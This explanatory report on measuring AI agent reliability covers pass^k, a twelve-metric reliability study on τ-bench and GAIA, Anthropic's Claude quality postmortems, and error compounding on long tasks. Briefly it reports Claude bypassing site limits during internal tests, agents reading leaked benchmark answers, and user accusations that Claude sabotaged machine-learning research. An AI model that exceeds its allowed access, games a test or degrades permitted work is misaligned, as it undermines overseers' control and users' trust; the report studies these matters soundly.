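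Anthropic responded to the October findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This is the same kind of control as Replit's separate databases, and it probably reduces the possible harm more than further training would in the short run. Anthropic said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use, according to Sizov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. But Anthropic can't use these evaluations to observe how its models behave on the live web, where many of its customers use them.

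## Running the same task many times

A deletion that happens once in 10,000 tasks is too rare for ordinary testing to find, but most of an agent's failures are common enough to measure. Evaluators usually run each task in a test set once and report the share solved, which doesn't show whether the agent would solve the same task again.

Suppose two agents each solve 80% of a test set. The first has an 80% chance of success on every task. The second always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest. A single pass can't distinguish them, but pass^5 can. Pass^5 is the probability that all five runs of a task succeed. Averaged over the tasks, it is 0.8^5, or 0.33, for the first agent and 0.80 for the second.

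The second agent is usually easier to build a product on, because the team can find out which tasks it fails and send those to a person. The first agent could fail on any request. But if the team has a dependable way to check each answer and try again, the first agent is better. The chance that at least one of its five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%, while the second agent stays at 80%.

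Pan and colleagues say that average benchmark accuracy measures only what a system can do, and they want developers to report the all-of-k figure as well.

### Simulated customers

The measure comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The agent can read and change the database of a simulated shop or airline, and it must follow a written policy. GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The test has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks.

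In one shop task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer will take whichever saves more money but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if it returns the bottle, makes no other change to the database, and includes the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages.

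Software grades this test by comparing the final database with the correct one, so no person or language model has to. But this check can miss bad conduct along the way. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent would break the policy and still pass if it returned the bottle without asking the customer to confirm.

To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for a task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, and the tester averages it over the tasks:

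pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, then C(6, 4) is 15 and C(8, 4) is 70, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 0.21. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.75^4, or 0.32. That shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because errors above the true success rate raise the result more than equal errors below it lower the result.

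In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. GPT-4o was therefore between the two imaginary agents. It solved some tasks nearly every time and others on some runs but not others.

GPT-4 plays the customer and phrases the same request differently each time, so pass^k on this test measures both how well an agent handles varied conversations and how much the agent's own output varies.

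### Twelve metrics for reliability

Rabanser and colleagues, whose risk formula appeared earlier in the discussion of the deleted database, treat repeatability as one part of reliability. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and gave each two to four metrics. All twelve metrics run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. In the table, p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, c is the agent's stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

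| Dimension | Metric | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)² |
| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| | Resources | exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
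| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy with altered data formats ÷ normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate |
| | Discrimination | Share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
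| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity when it broke one |

Each of the three robustness ratios is capped at 1, even if the agent does better with the change than without it. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability.

Outcome consistency is 1 for a task that the agent always solves or always fails. It is 0.36 for a task solved in four of five runs and 0.04 for one solved in three of five. The score overstates consistency when there are few runs, because random results often agree by chance. An agent whose result on each run was a coin toss would average 0.2 over five runs, although its true consistency is 0.

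According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's public dashboard, an early version of the formula mistakenly gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The old scores are therefore the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, which predates the correction, lists an accuracy of 67.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.538, or 14 of 26 tasks. The model can't have solved more than those 14 tasks every time, so its pass^5 was at most 54%.

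### The experiment

In the final study, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models range from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The tests were τ-bench's airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps.

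Each agent in the paper attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so most of the remaining variation came from causes such as rounding. They warn that this may make agents look more repeatable than they are at the settings that give the best accuracy.

GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those of real users. In other runs, software changed the format of dates and the names of data fields, or made tools fail. When an agent finished a task, the researchers asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the traces for broken rules, such as changing an account without checking the customer's identity.

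The table shows three of the models. The τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GAIA scores come from Princeton's GAIA *Benchmark* page.

| | τ-bench: Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GAIA: Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
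| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

### Consistency stayed low

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA almost doubled while outcome consistency barely changed. Claude 3 Haiku was as consistent on GAIA as the best models in the study because it failed nearly every task on every run. An agent with accuracy near 0% or 100% has little room to be inconsistent, so outcome consistency clearly depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. Comparing the two GPT models is fairer because their accuracies are about equally far from 50%.

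The τ-bench scores look better, but they rest on little data. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% fits 62 successes in 78 attempts, or three runs of each of the 26 tasks, and can't come from five runs. The other models' scores also fit three runs. In that case, GPT-5.5 would have had mixed results on 5 tasks and GPT-5.2 on 6, which is no real difference. GPT-5.5 would have solved 18 or 19 tasks all three times, for a pass^3 of about 70%.

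Agents also vary in how they reach an answer. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for using a similar mix of actions from run to run and 0.53 for doing them in a similar order. Its resource consistency score of 0.61 means its cost, running time and other resource use typically varied by about half their average. Variation that large would make budgeting difficult even if every answer were right.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. But they acknowledge that a brainstorming tool should give varied answers and that a team can leave out any metric that doesn't suit its product.

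### Rewording a request still changed outcomes

Tool faults hardly affected most models, but rewording a request often lowered their accuracy. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Princeton gives Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most accurate models, a score of 0.86, meaning its accuracy fell from 76% to about 66% when the questions were phrased more casually. On τ-bench, most of the leading models lost little accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions, whereas an agent that slightly misreads a GAIA question may start an entirely different search.

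The rewordings weren't always equivalent to the originals. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify them. Rewordings like that would make models look more robust than they are.

The high scores for tool faults are less reassuring than they seem. The software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published code outline, it then retried each failed call up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70% on successive tries. After the retries, 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have remained, so the agent would have seen an error in about 2% of its calls, which is a mild test. Even so, GPT-5.2 kept only 62% of its GAIA accuracy.

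### Confidence and rule-following improved

Calibration improved a great deal. On τ-bench, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 67 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 11 for GPT-5.5. Rabanser and colleagues found that Claude models were generally the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model consistently underconfident on GAIA.

An agent can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help a team decide which answers to distrust. If it solves 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for choosing which tasks to pass to a person. Discrimination measures whether confidence is higher for successes than for failures, and random confidence values would score 0.5. Discrimination on GAIA hasn't clearly improved with newer models. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved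 79% of the questions and scored 0.57 on discrimination, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 47% and scored 0.77.

This limits the value of abstention. If discrimination is 0.57 and a team sends a person the fifth of an agent's tasks with the lowest confidence, those tasks will contain only slightly more failures than a random fifth would.

Rule-following improved even more than calibration. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench attempts, while GPT-5.5 did so in 6%. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues say that most violations were of low to moderate severity, but GPT-5.5's violations on τ-bench had an average severity of 0.6, above the 0.5 they assign to a medium violation. GPT-4o, a much weaker model than the ones it was judging, made these judgments, and the researchers list their reliance on a language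 model as a limitation.

Averaging safety into the overall score could hide common violations as well as rare disasters. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku's overall score is 0.70, the average of 0.74 for consistency, 0.38 for predictability and 0.98 for robustness. Its safety score is 0.55. Including safety with equal weight would lower the overall score only to 0.66, even though the agent broke the rules in most of its attempts.

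The study's main conclusion is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The overall scores support this, but they exaggerate the difference. Averaged over both tests, accuracy rose from 17% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71% for GPT-5.5, while reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84. Reliability had much less room to improve, partly because a weak agent gets credit for failing consistently. Accuracy closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, and reliability closed 48%.

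### Faults in the tests

Some of the apparent unreliability of agents came from faulty tests. Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks for their main results, which they compared with results for the full set.

Removing the faulty tasks raised accuracy substantially. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it rose from 52.8% to 71.8%, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models. For GPT-5.2 at a very high effort setting, it rose from 51.6% on Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* page to the 67.7% mentioned earlier, and calibration rose from 0.68 to 0.81. Calibration improved because an agent looks overconfident when it solves a faulty task, reports high confidence and is marked wrong. Safety scores also improved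 for almost all agents.

Consistency didn't reliably improve. One likely reason is that a wrong answer key can make an agent fail every time, and the formula counts that as perfect consistency.

The GAIA tests had the opposite problem, because agents could find the answers. Princeton's team found that agents could open a folder containing a file with the correct answer, and that file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents browsing the web went straight to a site that hosted a copy of the answers. The team fixed all three problems before producing the final results. It also fixed bugs that had made tasks harder than intended, including missing software that caused agents to fail every task with a spreadsheet.

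An older Princeton leaderboard had a similar leak. In December 2025, Princeton announced on its *TAU-bench Airline* page that it had removed one agent's results because the worked examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test.

Repeated runs can help find faulty test tasks. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected every task that it rarely or never solved. A team can do the same with its own test set, checking the answer key first when an agent fails a task every time. If the agent solves the task only sometimes, the result in the key is probably achievable and the agent or the instructions need work. This method won't catch a wrong key that matches the agent's mistake, so someone should also read a sample of the tasks the agent always passes.

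### Whether better models make these metrics unnecessary

A model that solved every task would also be perfectly consistent, and it could be perfectly calibrated by always reporting 100% confidence. This might suggest that reliability follows from capability and does not need to be measured separately.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with 100% accuracy, but argue that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests. Below 100%, two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Developers can debug or block the tasks a model fails on if they are the same each time, but not if they change from run to run. A model can also be highly accurate on the benchmark's wording and much less accurate on other wordings.

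The objection does get stronger as accuracy rises. If an agent solves 95% of its attempts, its true outcome consistency can't be below 0.81, and at 99% it can't be below 0.96. But a heavy user will still notice the remaining failures. If each request independently has a 99% chance of success, the chance that 100 requests all succeed is 37%.

How reliable an agent needs to be also depends on whether a person reviews its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably. It may be a useful assistant with that review, but not if it acts alone.

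The newest models in the study predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the exact scores are already out of date. Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors, but no more reliable on GAIA and only slightly more reliable on τ-bench. There is less evidence on later models. The *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard*, which covers a successor to τ-bench, lists Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 4 Argon at between 78.7% and 80.2%. It is weak evidence because it seems to copy another site's figures, and faulty tasks might again be lowering the scores. If the scores are right, these models are still well short of the accuracy that would be enough on its own to make them reliable.

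Comparing Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis' factual knowledge test gives better evidence, at least about predictability, because the model that knew more was also much more likely to guess.

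## Drops in Claude's output quality that tests missed

Repeated runs show how dependable one version of a system is, but before a release a team has to compare two versions, and small differences are easy to miss. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude had got worse, while Anthropic's own tests missed the problem. The company published a detailed postmortem each time.

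### Three faults in the servers

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells it through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and early September.

The first was a routing error. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests there. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished deploying it by 18 September.

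The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the middle of the answer. Other users got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

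The third fault was in the code that picks each token. This code first narrows the list to the most likely candidates. On TPUs, Anthropic did this with a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely candidates. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, made the method return completely wrong results for some batch sizes, sometimes leaving out the most likely token.

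An earlier workaround had been hiding this bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that the most likely token was sometimes dropped at temperature zero. The following August, they found an apparent cause. Two parts of the calculation used different precision, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. The engineers fixed this in new code released on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates) and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed the compiler bug.

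Anthropic confirmed that the third fault affected Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports suggested the same bug. It couldn't reproduce the problem in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. It then switched to the exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

### Why diagnosis took weeks

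Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also made spot checks and released each change to a small group first. None of this caught the faults. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. If one bad token causes a coding agent to write a syntax error, the agent may see the error message and correct it. It then still passes the test, even though the same mistake would make a user's session slower and more confusing.

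Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially those that users haven't sent in as feedback. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company as saying that this protects users but keeps engineers from examining the interactions they need to reproduce a bug.

The complaints were hard to interpret. Early ones looked like the normal variation in user feedback. Later ones described different symptoms on different platforms, so they didn't point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's routing change.

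Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish a working server from a broken one and running evaluations continuously on the servers customers use. It also added a test for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating feedback without giving up privacy.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who noticed an "apparent absence of unit tests" and objected that Anthropic planned mostly to add more evaluations. A unit test checks a small piece of code against a known answer. The criticism seems fair for the third fault, because the approximate method should always rank the same token first as the exact one, and a unit test could check this without a benchmark or grader. A unit test might still have missed the fault, because the bug appeared or disappeared depending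 on unrelated operations and on whether debugging tools were on.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The problems in 2026 were in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and two related products, not in the servers or the models. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

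| | Lower effort | Lost reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 4 March | 26 March | 16 April |
| Ended | 7 April | 10 April | 20 April |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |
| Tests before release | Evaluations showed slightly lower quality and much less delay | Code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, use by employees | Several weeks of internal testing with no regressions |

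The first change lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, so the model spent less time thinking before it answered. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could switch back, but most kept the default, and they told Anthropic that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic's evaluations had shown a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says that the evaluations caught none of the three problems, which isn't quite right for this one.

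The second change was meant to save money and time when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then, Anthropic's servers had discarded their stored copy of the processed conversation and had to process it again. The program was supposed to remove Claude's old reasoning once, before this step, so that the servers had less to process, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude could still see its earlier actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, and it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, since the servers could no longer reuse stored work.

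Employees didn't notice the bug, partly because an internal experiment and a change in how the program displayed reasoning made it hard to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause once they started looking for it. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third change added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had run evaluations without finding a regression. During the investigation, it ran a broader set and removed lines from the prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic took the line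 out.

Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. It also reset every subscriber's usage limits.

### How many tasks it takes to detect a 3-point drop

Anthropic doesn't publish the score before the drop or the number of tasks in the evaluation. Suppose the score really fell from 80% to 77%, and the team tests each version on its own random sample of n tasks. If the pass rate is p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 80% and 0.1771 at 77%. The standard error of the difference between the two measured scores is therefore √(0.3371/n).

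By the usual standard, a team treats a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, a threshold that an unchanged system would cross only 5% of the time. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short about half the time. To detect the drop 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

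0.03 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(0.3371/n)

n = 2.8² × 0.3371 ÷ 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The team needs about 2,940 tasks for each version. A common shortcut, which uses 0.16 as the variance for both versions, gives roughly 2,800. Detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many tasks.

Running both versions on the same tasks usually reduces the number a lot, because a hard task then lowers both scores and the effect cancels out. Only the tasks on which the versions disagree matter. Let b be the share of tasks that only the old version passes and c the share that only the new one passes. The drop is b − c, and:

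n = 2.8² × [b + c − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

If the old and new versions disagree on 10% of tasks, a 3-point drop means that 6.5% of tasks went from pass to fail and 3.5% went from fail to pass. Detecting that drop takes about 860 tasks, of which the team would expect 56 to go from pass to fail and 30 from fail to pass. If the versions disagree on only 5%, about 430 tasks are enough.

Pairing doesn't always help. If each agent's chance of success were the same on every task, the two agents' results on a given task would be independent. They would disagree on about 34% of tasks, and the formula would again give 2,940.

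The two versions should also run on identical machines. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model scored 6 percentage points higher on a coding benchmark without limits on memory and processing power. The company advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups match. Its engineers also had the impression that scores vary with the time of day, so alternating between the two versions is safer than running one in the morning and the other at night.

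Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, and adding more as the agent matures. With 50 independent tasks per version, a team whose agent passes 80% of them could reliably detect only a fall of about 25 points or more. The guide also recommends a separate regression suite that the agent passes nearly 100% of the time. Scores near 100% vary less, so about 420 tasks per version would detect a fall from 99% to 96%. But a change that hurts the agent on hard tasks may not affect its scores on such easy ones.

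Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms. If a team runs 20 independent evaluations on an unchanged system, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant drop. A drop on just one of Anthropic's evaluations would therefore have been weak evidence by itself. Both models showed the drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation, though both results may reflect quirks of the same tasks. Removing the line was still sensible, because shorter answers weren't worth much risk to code quality.

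### Repeated runs and related tasks

A team with too few tasks can run each one several times, but this reduces only the noise from the model's randomness. Suppose all the disagreement in the 860-task example is random, and the change lowers the chance of success equally on every task. Running each task five times on each version would then cut the number of tasks needed to about 170, with the total number of runs unchanged. But if the change reliably breaks some tasks and fixes others, repeating them gives the same results, and the team still needs 860 different tasks to learn how the change affects tasks in general.

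Tasks that resemble each other also provide less information than their number suggests. Ten tasks based on the same code repository may all fail because the agent can't install one piece of software. If tasks come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the number needed for independent tasks has to be multiplied by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten tasks per repository and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 2,940 tasks then provide only as much statistical power as 1,050 independent ones, and the team would need about 8,200 to get the power it wanted. Taking fewer tasks from each of many more repositories would work better.

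### When a test finds no failures

A test will often miss a rare fault. If each of n independent runs fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. That rate is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For an agent that deleted nothing in 1,000 runs, it gives the earlier limit of 0.3%.

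When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a test of 100 independent requests would have had about a 45% chance of including no misrouted requests. By the same rule, a 95% chance of including at least one takes about 375 requests (3/0.008). Even then, the test could miss the error because the misrouted request's answer might look fine. A test that sent requests straight to a server would bypass the faulty routing however many it sent.

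### Gradual release and soak periods

In a gradual release, a team gives the new version to a small share of users, compares them with everyone else and expands the release only if nothing has got worse. This comparison helps with a problem that delayed both of Anthropic's investigations, the difficulty of telling a real decline from normal variation in complaints. If the team chose the users at random, normal variation affects both groups about equally, so a difference between them probably comes from the new version.

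Suppose 2% of sessions normally end with the user reporting a bad answer, and a change raises this to 2.5%. By the earlier formula, the team needs about 13,800 sessions in each group to detect the difference 80% of the time. A small company can't collect that many, but a company with a popular product can do so quickly. The team should assign each user to one version, because sessions from the same user are related and because quality that changes from one message to the next is confusing.

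A soak period, the minimum time a change must spend at one stage before it goes to more people, is useful for faults that take time to appear. The bug that discarded Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an automated test that finishes in ten minutes would never trigger it. A few days of real use would have included many such sessions. Anthropic now plans soak periods and gradual releases for any change that might make Claude less capable.

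These methods work only if the team measures something that the fault affects. In 2025, Anthropic was already releasing changes to a small group first, but this did not catch the faults.

### What an error budget would have caught

An error budget based on status codes would have missed all six problems. One that counted wrong answers might have caught some, but probably not the small ones. Suppose the objective is 95% good answers over 30 days, 4% of answers are normally bad, and half of all misrouted requests get bad answers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the failure rate would rise only to 4.4%, which is within the budget. In the worst hour, with 16% misrouted, it would reach 11.4%. At that burn rate of 2.3, an hour would use only about 0.3% of the 30-day budget, and Google's rules wouldn't page anyone until an hour had used 2%.

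A lasting drop of 3 percentage points can also stay within an error budget. If a system normally succeeds 80% of the time and the team therefore sets its target at 75%, the system can fall to 77% and stay there without missing the target.

An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across users. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident page from the time, says the routing error affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is partly because people send many messages. At an error rate of 0.8%, about a third of users who each sent 50 messages would be affected if the errors were independent. But the errors weren't independent. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, that user's next messages were likely to go there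 too, so some people got a long series of worse answers. The misrouting rate also differed by platform, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

Suppose that 2% of users are stuck on a bad server, where half their requests fail, and that everyone else has a failure rate of 0.5%. The overall failure rate is 1.49%, so a service with a 98% success target is within its error budget. But that 2% of users experience two-thirds of the failures, and the product is close to useless for them.

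A team can add a second objective that counts users, such as having at least 90% of requests succeed for at least 99.5% of users. In this example, only about 98% of users would reach 90%, so the service would miss the objective. The measure should leave out users with only a few requests, since one failure in five requests would put a user below 90%.

Splitting the results by platform, type of chip and software version also helps, although each extra group means smaller samples and another chance of a false alarm. For the routing error, a much simpler indicator was the number of ordinary requests reaching the long-text servers, which should have been zero. Counting those requests requires no judgment about the answers and no access to private conversations.

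Two other incidents show how much faster a company can react when a fault produces error messages. In January 2026, mismatched server settings again made Anthropic's software route requests badly, this time to Opus 4.5, and some servers became overloaded. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) puts the total disruption at about two hours, whereas the routing error of the previous August had lasted a month before Anthropic released a fix. In June, about 10% of requests to several models began failing at 17:23 UTC, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) shows that it announced an investigation six minutes later.

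### What users noticed

Users noticed the declines before Anthropic's tests detected them, and the company says their reports helped it find the causes. Some users also analyzed the problem in depth. Stella Laurenzo examined 6,852 files of Claude Code sessions, with 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away. InfoQ says the postmortem doesn't verify every claim in that audit, but that the symptoms closely match the three causes. A team could track such changes in behavior automatically, without judging whether the code was correct.

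People who watch an agent work can notice a decline and step in. In an automated process, the same decline may go unnoticed until several tasks later, as one Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out. A company that runs Claude this way needs its own tests, run on the product it actually uses. In 2026, tests through Anthropic's API would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in Claude Code.

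Users are worse at telling why quality has fallen than at noticing that it has. Many suspected Anthropic of weakening its models to save money, which the company denied both times. In November 2026 some users accused Claude of sabotaging their machine learning research. According to Pearl's *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers when it serves the model, but that it had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. A regression test would show a customer that the model had become worse at this work, but not whether the supplier had intended it.

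## A million-step puzzle solved without an error

A drop in accuracy of a few percentage points is hard to detect in a test of single tasks, but it can ruin a long task because errors compound. If errors are independent and the system can't recover from them, a system with 99% accuracy per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, the same as its chance of handling 100 separate requests without a failure. At 96% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is less than 2%. At 99%, the chance of completing 1,000 steps is only 0.004%. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use figures like these to argue that developers should assume some calls to a model will fail and build systems that tolerate those failures.

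Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps that a system can complete with probability s is:

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A system that is 99% accurate on each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error, and at 99.9% it has an even chance of completing 693. An improvement that looks tiny on a benchmark of single questions therefore lets the system complete tasks ten times as long with the same reliability.

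A system needs an error rate of about one in 1.5 million steps to have an even chance of completing a million steps without an error. In November 2025, researchers completed a million-step task with a small, cheap model that made an error roughly once in 1,000 steps. They did this by correcting errors at every step.

### Whether the error rate is constant

The calculation above assumes that a system is as likely to fail on the last step as on the first. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and measured each task's length by how long it took people. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that the results roughly matched a similar assumption, that an agent has a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. An agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds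 half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the agent's chance of success.

The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks. Ord's model predicts an 80% success rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The model predicts a 99% success rate on 51-second tasks.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has a second number for how the failure rate changes over time. A value of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling one. The value was below 1 for every agent, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. At 0.6, an agent with a 50% success rate on one-hour tasks would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks, instead of the 25% expected with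 a constant rate. But its 99% horizon would shrink from about 50 seconds to about 3. The curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, so Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task these agents can do with 99% reliability.

Even the falling failure rate may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure each hour and the other half carry a 50% chance. In the first hour, 30% of runs fail. Most of the surviving runs are on the easier tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour and 19% in the third. The overall failure rate falls although the rate for each task is constant. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't rule it out, or even rule out a rate that rises during each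 task.

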